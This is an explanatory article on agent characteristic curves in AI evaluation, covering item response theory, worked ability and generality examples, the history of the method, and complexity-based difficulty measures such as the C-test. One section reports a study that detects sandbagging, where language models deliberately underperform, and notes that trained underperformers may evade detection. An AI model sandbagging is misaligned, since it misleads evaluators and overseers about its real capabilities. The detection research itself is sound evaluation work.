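# Agent characteristic curves: measuring capability against task difficulty

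## What the curve plots and where it came from

An agent characteristic curve plots how often one agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty. Difficulty is on the horizontal axis, and the success rate, from 0 to 1, is on the vertical axis. The idea comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, where researchers have analysed human test results this way since the 1940s. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, and several colleagues brought it into the evaluation of artificial intelligence because they wanted to describe what a system can do in terms that aren't specific to one test.

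Developers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and report the average score, or the share of tasks each system solved. This score depends on the tasks as well as the system, because a benchmark's builders can raise every system's score by adding easy tasks or lower it by adding hard ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the expected score as the mean of an agent's chances of success over the population of tasks, so a change in either the agent or the mix of tasks can move it. The average also doesn't show which tasks a system failed. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) notes that two systems with the same average can differ greatly if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

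### Item response theory

Exams for people have the same problem, since a score of 60% on an easy exam shows less ability than 60% on a hard one. The main remedy is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each question or task (an "item") from a table of right and wrong answers. Neither ability nor difficulty can be observed directly, and the models place both on one scale.

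Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, adapt these models to AI, with programs in place of students and problems in place of exam questions. The fullest version they give has three parameters for each item, and its name is accordingly the three-parameter logistic model:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\theta)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the ability of the agent attempting the item. The difficulty *b* is the item's position on the ability scale. If guessing plays no part, it is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point, and so how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker agents. The guessing parameter *c* is the minimum chance of success, which is the chance that an agent with no ability gets the item right. It would be about 0.25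 on a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options.

For an item with *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, and an agent of ability 4, the exponent is −2 × (4 − 3) = −2, and *e* to the power −2 is about 0.135. The fraction is then 0.9 / 1.135, or 0.79, and adding the floor of 0.1 gives a chance of success of 0.89. An agent of ability 3 has a chance of 0.55, and one of ability 2 has a chance of 0.21. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances for abilities 4 and 2 would be 0.66 and 0.44, so the item would be much less useful for telling which agent was better. Plotting the chance of success against ability for one item gives an item characteristic curve, which rises in an S shape from the floor towards 1.

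Many applications use fewer parameters. The two-parameter model sets *c* to zero, which suits tasks such as video games, where an agent that acts at random scores poorly. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, also gives all items the same discrimination, so they differ only in difficulty.

Ability and difficulty are defined in terms of each other, because able agents are those that solve difficult items and difficult items are those that only able agents solve. A procedure by the statistician Allan Birnbaum therefore estimates them alternately. It starts from rough abilities, such as each agent's number of correct answers, and fits the item parameters as if those abilities were true. It then re-estimates the abilities from the fitted items, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The only input is the table of results. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo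 stress that the estimates may change when somebody adds or removes agents, so an item's difficulty in this sense depends partly on the group that attempted it.

The models also assume that more able agents do better on every item, a property called monotonicity. Occasionally a fitted item has negative discrimination, meaning weak agents solve it more often than strong ones. Psychometricians call such items abstruse and generally want to remove them from the test.

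### Holding the agent fixed

The formula depends on ability and difficulty only through their difference, θ − *b*. Varying the agent while holding the item fixed gives the item characteristic curve, and varying the item while holding the agent fixed gives the agent characteristic curve. An agent of ability 3, facing items that all have *a* = 2 and *c* = 0.1, succeeds with chance 0.89 at difficulty 2, 0.55 at difficulty 3 and 0.21 at difficulty 4. These are the earlier three values in reverse order, so the curve falls as difficulty rises. It exactly mirrors the item curve only because the items share the same discrimination and guessing floor. The psychologist John B. Carroll explicitly makes this assumption for his version of the curve, though real items vary in both respects.

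*CWE-bench* (2026), a current AI benchmark of 250 defensive computer security tasks, fits a Rasch model to the results of eleven AI agents that each attempted every task four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest. Sixty-six tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so its predicted chance of success on each is below 50%. That count ranges from 48 to 78 when the model is refitted to resampled data. Since a Rasch model gives every agent the same slope, the curves can differ only in position, and even an agent that failed easy tasks and solved hard ones would get a smooth falling curve.

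The general definition does without the logistic formula and so avoids this. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, a long set of notes on general intelligence, begins with any function that assigns each task a difficulty *h* of zero or more. He then counts a task as accomplished if the agent's expected result on it reaches some threshold, for instance if the agent would be right at least 70% of the time. The curve for agent *j* is

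$$\psi_j(h)=P(\text{agent } j \text{ accomplishes the task}\mid\text{the task has difficulty } h)$$

or, in words, the agent's average success over all tasks of difficulty *h*. Drawing it takes several tasks at each level. With one right-or-wrong answer per level, every point would be a 0 or a 1 and the line would jump about, so in practice evaluators group tasks of similar difficulty and plot the average of each group.

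This definition does not require the curve to fall. The reason to expect a fall depends on what difficulty means. If an item counts as difficult because most agents failed it, the group's average curve must fall as a matter of arithmetic, though an individual agent's curve may not. If difficulty means the resources a solution requires, the curve is expected to fall because every agent has limited resources. In an example from Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, a pocket calculator multiplies correctly until the numbers have more digits than it can handle. A flat or rising curve is a sign that the chosen scale does not track what makes the tasks hard for that agent, or that the agent has specialised in some of the harder tasks.

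The curve and the benchmark average are connected by a simple identity, which Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, uses to take the average apart:

$$\Psi=\sum_h p(h)\,\psi(h)$$

Ψ is the average of the agent's success ψ(*h*) at each difficulty *h*, weighted by *p*(*h*), the share of the test's tasks that have that difficulty. Changing the proportion of hard tasks therefore changes Ψ but not the curve ψ(*h*). The curve still depends on the mix of subjects, because each ψ(*h*) is an average over the test's tasks of difficulty *h*. Replacing the algebra problems at one difficulty with equally difficult geometry problems may well change the curve.

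### History and names

Psychologists arrived at this plot several times. In 1927 Edward L. Thorndike defined the "altitude" of a test-taker as the difficulty at which they answer a given percentage of questions correctly. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, trace the curve to papers that Charles Mosier published in 1940 and 1942. Mosier borrowed his method from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Psychophysicists find a listener's threshold by playing tones of varying loudness. Mosier treated a question's difficulty like a tone's loudness and looked for the difficulty at which a person fails half the time. When he compared estimates from the two halves of a test, this threshold was fairly reliable, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. His measure of how gradually a person's success declined as questions got harder reached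 only 0.55. Trabin and Weiss suspect that the low second figure discouraged other researchers, as nobody took up the idea for thirty years.

David Weiss rediscovered it in 1973 while developing computerised tests that adjust to the test-taker. He had grouped his items into levels of difficulty, noticed that people with similar overall results had different patterns across the levels, and called the resulting plot a "trace line". Vale and Weiss renamed it the "subject characteristic curve" in 1975 and checked whether it was stable. The curves from two sittings of a test shared 47% to 67% of their variance. In 1977 James Lumsden independently proposed a "person characteristic curve", based on a different theory, that a person's ability itself varies from moment to moment. Trabin and Weiss preferred "person response curve" and used that name again in a 1983 book chapter. Their 1979 study plotted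 the curves of 151 college students on 216 vocabulary items. The three-parameter model predicted the observed curve well for over 90% of the students.

Most of this work was meant to check test scores. A student who copies a few hard answers from a neighbour, or who misreads easy questions because English is a second language, produces a curve of the wrong shape, so the examiner knows the score is suspect. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001), in *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research*, were still refining the method for that use. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, was interested in the slope of the curve. He thought it was a property of the ability being tested and was the same for everyone, probably steep for telling musical pitches apart and shallow for knowing vocabulary. Later work on AI instead treats the slope, called generality,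 as a property of the individual agent.

The curve entered AI through a broader programme proposed by Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda in *Universal psychometrics* (2014), which aimed to measure cognitive abilities across what they call the machine kingdom. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that this term covers any cognitive system, biological, artificial or hybrid, individual or collective. Ordinary psychometrics cannot cover this range because its tests are highly specialised for humans. *Universal psychometrics* introduced the "agent response curve", which Hernández-Orallo described in his December 2014 note as the item curve of psychometrics with agents and items inverted. The note also shows two invented curves with equal areas beneath them, one for an agent that is better at easy tasks and one for an agent that is better at hard ones. He observes that which is preferable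 depends on what interests the evaluator. The curve in that note averages graded results, which can take any value from 0 to 1. A second note, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2018), which he first posted in March 2015, instead counts a result as a success if it falls within a set tolerance and as a failure if it is worse. He made this change because scores on different tasks may not be on comparable scales, in which case averaging them makes no sense.

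The present name appears in Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), whose ninth chapter, *From Tasks to Tests*, opens with a section called "Agent characteristic curves". A year later, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo announced that they would use the phrase for AI. The book also gives the curve a larger role. Its eighth chapter characterises a task by its policies, the procedures an agent could follow to carry it out, and treats difficulty as a search problem, in which a task is hard if a working policy is hard to find. The ninth chapter then uses that scale in constructing tests, choosing items by diversity, difficulty and discriminating power so that each reveals as much as possible about the agent. Adaptive tests depend on such choices because they pick each item based on the answers so far. The older names are still sometimes used, but both *On the Measure of a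 Model* and Hernández-Orallo's recent papers use "agent characteristic curve".

### Tasks and abilities

The curve builds on the distinction Hernández-Orallo draws in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system performs the tasks it was designed for. He includes in it assessment by human judges, benchmarks of problems, and contests between systems. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to characterise a system by its cognitive abilities, such as inductive reasoning or memory, which it might apply to tasks that nobody has yet specified.

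A plain average is often the right answer to a task-oriented question. A company that wants software to read its invoices should test it on the same mix of easy and difficult invoices that it receives, because the score should reflect that mix. The average fails when future tasks are unknown or will come in a different mix. An agent characteristic curve can help in those cases if its horizontal axis measures how much each task demands of the ability in question. Plotting success against difficulty for a miscellaneous set of tasks only gives a more detailed score on those tasks.

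The value of the curve thus depends largely on where the difficulties come from, and evaluators have three main sources. Population-based difficulty comes from the results of a group of agents, as in *CWE-bench*, so it cannot rank items that none of them has solved. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, considers this a serious drawback. Evaluators calculate intrinsic difficulty from the task and its solutions, typically from the length and running time of the simplest program that produces the answer. The third source is a human standard, either a written rubric that rates how much of an ability each task demands, as in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), or the time that people need for the task, which is the basis of the "time horizons" that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines.

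## Drawing the curve and reading ability and generality from it

An evaluator draws an agent characteristic curve from a table of results with a row for each agent and a column for each item. The evaluator assigns each item a difficulty, then either groups items of similar difficulty into bins and plots the agent's success rate in each bin, or fits a smooth curve to the individual results. Finally, the evaluator summarises the curve in one or two numbers, such as the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time.

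Suppose a test has ten items at each of five levels of difficulty, and agents A and B attempt all fifty.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items solved by A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Items solved by B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 30 |

Both agents score 60%, but A's curve stays close to 1 for three levels and then drops almost to zero, while B's declines steadily from 0.8 to 0.4.

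### Bins and fitted curves

Wide bins mix items of different difficulty and blur the place where the curve drops, while narrow bins hold so few items that the points jump about by chance. Even ten items per bin give an imprecise estimate. If an agent solves five of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.24 to 0.76, and narrowing that to 0.40–0.60 would take a hundred items. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 solves ten out of ten about 11% of the time, so A may well be less than perfect at the first two levels. In their study of video games, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo set a minimum of four bins with at least ten items in each, to keep some detail without spurious peaks.

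A fitted logistic curve uses all fifty results together, so sparse data affects it less. It describes each agent with a position and a steepness, which are about 3.5 and 4.4 for A and about 4.0 and 0.4 for B. However, the curve has a fixed, symmetrical shape, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over the same range of difficulty as from 0.5 to 0.1. It also approaches 1 on easy items, whereas some agents fail one easy item in ten and continue at that rate until they reach a sharp limit. The fit can account for these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which makes the limit look more gradual than it is.

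Guessing distorts both methods. If the fifty items were multiple-choice questions with four options, B's 40% at level 5 would mean that it could answer about 20% of them without guessing and got a quarter of the rest right by chance. Correcting every level this way lowers B's 50% point from 4.0 to about 2.75, well below A's, which hardly changes.

### Summarising the curve

Without guessing, the two usual thresholds, 50% and 80%, rank the agents in opposite orders. With the points joined by straight lines, A's curve crosses 50% at a difficulty of 3.5 and B's at 4.0, so B looks more capable. But A's curve crosses 80% at about 3.1 and B's at about 1, so A is much better for anyone who needs reliable results. Thorndike's definition of "altitude" doesn't specify the percentage, so the evaluator has to choose it based on how serious failures would be.

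Another common summary is the area under the curve. In this example it is the sum of the five success rates, which is 3.0 for both agents. The area uses the whole curve, but it depends on how the difficulty scale is spaced. Hernández-Orallo notes in his notes on general intelligence that even switching to a logarithmic scale changes it. If level 1 covered twice as much of the scale as each other level, the areas would be 4.0 for A and 3.8 for B. If level 5 did instead, they would be 3.0 and 3.4. Stretching the scale also moves the 50% points, but their order stays the same.

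The area also depends on the highest difficulty tested. B still solves 40% of the hardest items. If its success rate kept falling by 10 percentage points per level, three harder levels would add 0.6 to its area and almost nothing to A's. If an agent can succeed by guessing, its curve never reaches zero, and the area grows without limit as harder levels are added, unless the evaluator sets a maximum difficulty or counts only results above a threshold that guessing rarely reaches.

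The same curves explain how a benchmark's mix of items can decide which agent wins. The total score weights the success rate at each difficulty by that difficulty's share of the items. If 60% of the items are at level 1 and 10% at each other level, the scores are

$$\text{A}: 0.6(1.0)+0.1(1.0+0.9+0.1+0)=0.80$$

$$\text{B}: 0.6(0.8)+0.1(0.7+0.6+0.5+0.4)=0.70$$

If 60% of the items are at level 5 instead, A scores 30% and B scores 50%, even though the agents and their curves have not changed.

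The curve is thus independent only of the weight that a test's builders give each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo's 2014 note separates this choice from the choice of tasks. The curve may change if the builders assign difficulties by another method. The area under the curve also depends on the weights, since it is proportional to the total score on a test that weights all difficulties equally.

### Generality

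Neither the total score nor the area records the most obvious difference between A and B, which is how predictable they are at a given difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo measure this with what they call generality, one over the sum of the variances of the agent's results within each bin:

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}$$

For right-or-wrong answers, the variance in a bin with success rate ψ is ψ(1 − ψ). It is zero if the agent solves all or none of the items and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the agent solves half. A's variances are 0, 0, 0.09, 0.09 and 0, which sum to 0.18 and give a generality of about 5.6. B's are 0.16, 0.21, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.24, which sum to 1.10 and give a generality of about 0.9.

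These figures depend heavily on the bins, so comparisons make sense only between agents measured with the same bins. With all fifty items in a single bin, both agents would have a variance of 0.24 and a generality of about 4.2. With one item per bin, every variance would be zero and every agent's generality would be infinite.

A worse problem is that the formula measures only how consistent an agent is within each difficulty level, regardless of whether its successes are on the easy side. An agent that always fails has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite. An agent that fails every item at the two easiest levels and solves every item at the three hardest also has infinite generality, although this pattern is nearly the opposite of what the measure is meant to reward.

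Hernández-Orallo had set out another measure in his notes of March 2018, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, developed it for people, animals and machines. They call the area under the curve capability, *C*, and add a quantity *M* that weights each success by its difficulty:

$$C=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh,\qquad M=\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh,\qquad S=\sqrt{2M-C^2}$$

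*S* is the spread, and generality is now 1/*S*. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty *C* and nothing beyond it, *M* is *C*²/2, so the spread is zero. Moving successes from easy items to harder ones while keeping the area the same raises *M* and therefore the spread.

In the example, let level 1 cover difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 from 1 to 2, and so on. A's *M* is then 1.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 4.6, and its spread is the square root of 9.2 − 9, or about 0.45. B's *M* is 6.5 and its spread is 2. The table adds three invented agents for comparison.

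| Agent | Items solved at levels 1–5 | Area | First measure (1/sum of variances) | Spread | Second measure (1/spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 9, 1, 0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| B | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Same rate at every level | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Solves only harder items | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 3.0 | infinite | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Always fails | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

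The second measure correctly ranks the agent that solves only the harder items lowest. It still gives infinite generality to the agent that always fails, so generality means little without capability, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore plot spread against capability. Generality and capability can vary separately. Shifting a curve right by *k* units, with perfect success on the easier items this adds, raises capability by *k* and leaves generality unchanged.

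High generality is useful mainly because it makes an agent predictable. If two agents both have a spread of zero, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, and an evaluator who sees either agent solve an item can infer that it will solve all easier ones. The calculation needs no fitted model, which matters because real curves are often too jagged for their slope to be very informative.

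### The 2018 study of video games

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo drew these curves for two collections of video game results. The first covered 49 Atari 2600 games and about 40 techniques from about a dozen papers. Most of the techniques were based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The second came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs, called controllers, played five levels of each of 49 games five times, 28,175 trials in all. They counted an Atari result as a success if it matched or beat a human score, and counted a competition result as a success if the controller won at least as often as it lost.

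Every technique fell short of the human score on seven Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, and every technique beat it on *Krull*. The study dropped these eight games before fitting the curves, because there is nothing to fit when every technique has the same result. This left 41 Atari games and 154 levels from the competition. The dropped games included the Atari games that were hardest for AI at the time.

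The two-parameter model gave negative discriminations to four of the Atari games and six of the competition levels. One of these games was *Tennis*, which also had the highest difficulty. A program needs fairly elaborate behaviour to score any points in *Tennis*, but it can avoid heavy losses by never serving, which may explain why weak techniques did comparatively well. Removing the four Atari games left 37, slightly too few for four bins of ten.

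The fitted agent curves were parallel, as in a Rasch model, because ability is the model's only parameter for an agent and the authors assumed that items discriminate similarly at every difficulty. A Rasch model would even give A and B the same curve, because when all agents attempt the same items, its ability estimate depends only on how many they solve.

Unequal discriminations cause a different problem, because an agent's chance of success then no longer depends on difficulty alone. Without guessing, an agent of ability 4 has a 0.88 chance of solving an item of difficulty 3 if the item's discrimination is 2, and a 0.62 chance if it is 0.5. On an easier item, with difficulty 2 and discrimination 0.5, its chance is 0.73, so it is more likely to solve the harder item with discrimination 2 than this easier one. A curve drawn from such items therefore depends on which discriminations occur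 at each difficulty.

The curves the authors drew directly from the binned results were uneven and differed in slope. AIJim, a competition controller with a widely applicable search method, had high generality. NovTea, whose planning method was tuned for the competition, scored lower on generality although its results varied less overall. The authors used the slope at a score of one half as a proxy for generality and found that its correlation with ability was −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition. They concluded that progress on these games had not come with a significant loss of generality. The evidence for this is weak because, with 23 controllers, a correlation of −0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.44 to 0.39, and many of the Atari techniques were variants of one algorithm.

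Current evaluations can hide the same differences. In *CWE-bench*, whose Rasch curves all have the same slope, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and none on 68, with mixed results on 44. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which has a similar overall pass rate, passed all four on 132 and none on 52, with mixed results on 66. A steeper curve would produce more all-or-nothing results, but GPT-6 Astra's results could also mean that different tasks are hard for it.

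### Difficulty that depends on other agents

In both the video-game study and *CWE-bench*, adding agents can change every difficulty estimate. Suppose that difficulty is the share of agents that fail an item, and that six of ten agents solve item X while four solve item Y, so X is easier. If we add ten more agents, all versions of one system that solves Y and fails X, the totals become six of twenty for X and fourteen of twenty for Y. Y is now easier, so the curves of the original ten agents change shape even though their results are the same. This is a practical concern in AI because many systems on a leaderboard are closely related. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo removed Atari results that correlated above 0.99 with others.

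In their tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP*, Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) call this problem circularity, because one system's ability depends on the abilities of the others. They consider it especially serious in adversarial testing, where benchmark builders look for items that existing systems get wrong. These items look difficult because of how the builders chose them, and a new system with different weaknesses may answer them easily.

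This approach assigns no difficulty to items that no agent has attempted, so the curve can't be used to predict success on them. For items that agents have attempted but never solved, the results set a lower limit on difficulty but no upper limit, so any finite value comes from extra assumptions in the model. *CWE-bench* has 20 such items.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest several ways to address the scale's dependence on the population of agents tested. Evaluators can estimate the item parameters once and keep them fixed while they test new agents, re-estimating them only when the population has changed substantially. This makes successive agents comparable, but the original population still determines the scale. Evaluators can also calibrate the scale with agents whose strength they control. The two researchers cite an experiment that used the number of trees in a random forest,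 a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, as the gauge of ability. Calculating difficulty from the task itself would remove the dependence on the population entirely.

Evaluators can now predict the difficulty of new tasks. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch difficulties to AI agents' results on four programming benchmarks, then trained a linear model to predict those difficulties from features of the tasks. Some features were a language model's ratings, such as how much specialised knowledge a task requires. Others were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. The predictor used the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code.

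Ge and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the predictions scored 0.84. Assuming that each agent succeeds at its usual rate on every task scored 0.72, and a model fitted to all the results, including those on the new tasks, scored 0.95. The predictions were less accurate on a wholly new benchmark. After training on the other three benchmarks, the best predictor scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.57 for the usual-rate assumption and 0.91 for the fully fitted model. Ge and colleagues describe the predicted difficulties as a coarse first estimate. The estimates are also still population-based, because the predictor was trained on how hard tasks were for a particular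 set of agents.

### Agents that fail easy items and solve hard ones

A curve that rises or zigzags may be due to chance, faulty items, an unsuitable difficulty scale or a specialised agent. An AI system may also have seen the answers to some hard items in training.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 496 people on 23 mazes and based each maze's difficulty on features such as its size. Their version of generality runs from −1 to +1 and is zero for someone equally successful at every difficulty. The average was 0.31, and about 13% of the participants were below zero, which means they did relatively badly on the easy mazes. The researchers suggest that these people may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as greedily taking the nearest reward. With so few mazes per person, some of the negative values are probably due to chance.

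A more worrying explanation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They then prompted models to underperform and looked for answer patterns that were improbable given each model's estimated ability. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of honest models, the method caught 90% of the runs in which a model underperformed on certain categories of question and 97% of the runs in which it underperformed in response to a trigger in the question. If one model in a hundred were sandbagging, only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so a flag is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself.

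The method worked less well when a model lowered its performance uniformly, because the resulting curve looks like that of an ordinary, weaker model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84% of those runs by comparing the model's ability on 40 items with its own earlier record, but an evaluator won't have such a record for a new model. They caution that models trained to underperform would probably be harder to detect than the prompted ones they tested.

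## Difficulty calculated from the simplest solution

An evaluator can calculate a task's intrinsic difficulty, which does not depend on test results, from the length of its simplest solution. If a few lines of code can do one task and the shortest program for another takes several pages, the second task is harder.

### Acceptable solutions

In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo defines the difficulty of a task μ as the length of the shortest policy that performs acceptably on it:

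$$h(\mu)=\min\{L(\pi):\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]\ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

*L*(π) is the length of policy π in bits, and E[*R*(π, μ)] is its expected result on task μ, from 0 to 1. The tolerance ε is the largest shortfall from a perfect result that the evaluator will accept. With a tolerance of 0.2, a policy is acceptable if it averages at least 0.8, even if it occasionally fails completely.

Without a tolerance, the definition would measure how hard it is to do a task perfectly. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes an invented environment whose best policy has a complexity of 30, although a policy of complexity 14 does almost as well. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 note takes a more concrete case from animal research, in which the agent sees two panels, each with between 1 and 16 dots of various sizes, and must choose the panel with fewer. A program that samples 100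 random points in each panel, and picks the panel where fewer of them land on a dot, is right 87% of the time without counting the dots. Many animal studies require only 80%, so the program would be acceptable by their standard. With a tolerance of 5% it would not be, and the difficulty would depend on the shortest program that was accurate enough, perhaps one that counts the dots.

The definition uses the complexity of the solution because a complicated task may have a trivial solution. Suppose an environment shows the agent a random string of bits and rewards it for repeating each bit. No short program can generate the string, so any description of the environment is long, and so is the list of correct actions. But "copy the input" is a very short policy. Using the solution's complexity is the main difference between Hernández-Orallo's approach and the measure of machine intelligence that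 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which weights each environment by its simplicity.

A simple environment cannot require a long policy, at least if computing time is unlimited. A program that contains a description of the environment can simulate it, try every policy and use the best one, so the best policy never needs to be much longer than that description. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so a short program could play perfectly with unlimited time. No real player has unlimited time, so measuring difficulty by the length of the policy alone makes chess look much easier than it is.

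### Why the curve must reach zero

Defining difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy conveniently guarantees that an agent's characteristic curve is zero at every difficulty above the length of the agent's own program. Suppose that program is 80 bits long and performs acceptably on some task. The program is itself an acceptable policy, so the shortest one is at most 80 bits long, and the task's difficulty is at most 80. The agent therefore fails every task of difficulty above 80.

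The area under the curve is then finite, and at most *L* for an agent of *L* bits, because the curve never exceeds 1. The evaluator therefore does not have to choose a maximum difficulty or give hard tasks less weight. The proof relies on scoring each task as either acceptable or not, since small partial scores could keep the curve above zero at every difficulty.

This limit is far too high to be useful for current AI systems. A model's 14 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up 56 billion bits. Hernández-Orallo suggests that in practice a test could stop at a difficulty of about 200, since an agent without prior knowledge would have to search among roughly 2^200 policies to find one that long.

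### Adding running time

To account for time, Hernández-Orallo adds the logarithm of the number of steps *S* that the policy takes:

$$Kt(\mu)=\min_{\pi\ \text{acceptable}}\{L(\pi)+\log_2 S(\pi,\mu)\}$$

This adapts Levin complexity, which Leonid Levin defined for programs that output a given string. The sum comes from his universal search, which runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The search takes about 2^*ℓ* × *τ* steps to finish a program of *ℓ* bits that needs *τ* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is *ℓ* + log₂ *τ*. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps, the search takes about 2^30 steps, or a billion, so the difficulty is 30. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the number of search steps. In the dot task, sampling 100 points instead of 10 hardly lengthens the program but takes ten times as long, which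 adds about 3.3 bits.

Including running time in the difficulty removes the guarantee that the curve reaches zero. A task can now be difficult because every acceptable policy takes an enormous number of steps, even if one of those policies is a very short program. An 80-bit agent that runs for long enough can therefore succeed at difficulties far above 80, with no upper limit. Limiting the test to *T* steps restores the guarantee, because any task that an agent of *L* bits then solves acceptably has a difficulty of at most *L* + log₂ *T*. With a limit of a billion steps, the 80-bit agent's curve reaches zero by a difficulty of about 110.

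### The C-test of 1998

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado first used Levin complexity in a real test in 1998. Their C-test asked people to continue series of letters, as many IQ tests do. They generated the series with programs for a very simple computer and searched the possible programs to find each series' difficulty. Here the task and the solution have the same complexity, because the program that generates a series is also the pattern that the test-taker must find.

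They also rejected series with more than one plausible continuation. The series *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c*, if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or with *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice. They called a series unquestionable if no program of similar length predicted a different next letter.

In preliminary results, people's success rate fell as difficulty rose and was very low from about difficulty 8 on. Their scores also correlated with their IQ results. The lowest and highest difficulties did little to distinguish people, so most of the information came from the levels in between.

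Legg and Joel Veness pointed out that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program had required running over two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replied that test designers need to do this only once, before the test, and that psychometricians likewise put most of their effort into preparing good items. His reply is reasonable for short programs, but each added symbol multiplies the number of candidates, so enumeration cannot be used to calculate the difficulty of items that would challenge a strong AI system.

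The simple computer also has no built-in facts about the world, so a program for it must spell out even the days of the week. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. The shortest programs for a string on two general-purpose computers differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. But that constant may be larger than all the difficulties in a practical test.

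### C-test ONE

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, which replaces the simple computer with a language model, the "reference machine". Its programs are instructions in English, and a phrase such as "the kings and queens of England" is enough to produce a long sequence. The length of an instruction is the number of bits needed to encode it under the model's probabilities, so a word with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits. The running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model generates.

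Difficulty also depends on the part of the sequence that the test-taker sees:

$$Kt(\text{next terms}\mid\text{terms shown})=\min_p\{c(p\mid\text{terms shown})+\log_2\tau\}$$

Here *c* is the cost of description *p* once the model has read the terms shown, and *τ* is the number of tokens the model generates. The description only has to supply what those terms do not make obvious. If the model continues the sequence without a description, *c* is zero.

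Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model, wrote the items. Given a theme, a number of facts to recall and a number of operations to apply, it wrote a rule and the sequence the rule produces. An item was valid if repeated runs of the rule gave the same sequence. The model then restated the rule in other ways and wrote rival rules that fitted the opening terms but predicted a different next one. The software added mechanical rivals, such as repeating the terms shown. An item passed if every rival was over 20.6 bits longer than the shortest statement of the true rule, measured with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. That margin is the length of the shortest exception clause, so "the same rule, except for the next term" does not count as a serious rival. If a rival was within that margin, the test showed more terms, up to 60.

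Finally, the reference machine had to continue the sequence using a description. The simplest description that worked set the difficulty, and items with a working description were called "certified". For example, one sequence begins *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*. Without a description, Qwen3-14B treated the letters as numbers and failed. With "nth month" (38.4 bits), it produced only four of the twenty required terms. "Month names reversed" (39.5 bits) worked after 1,792 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, so the item's difficulty is 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits.

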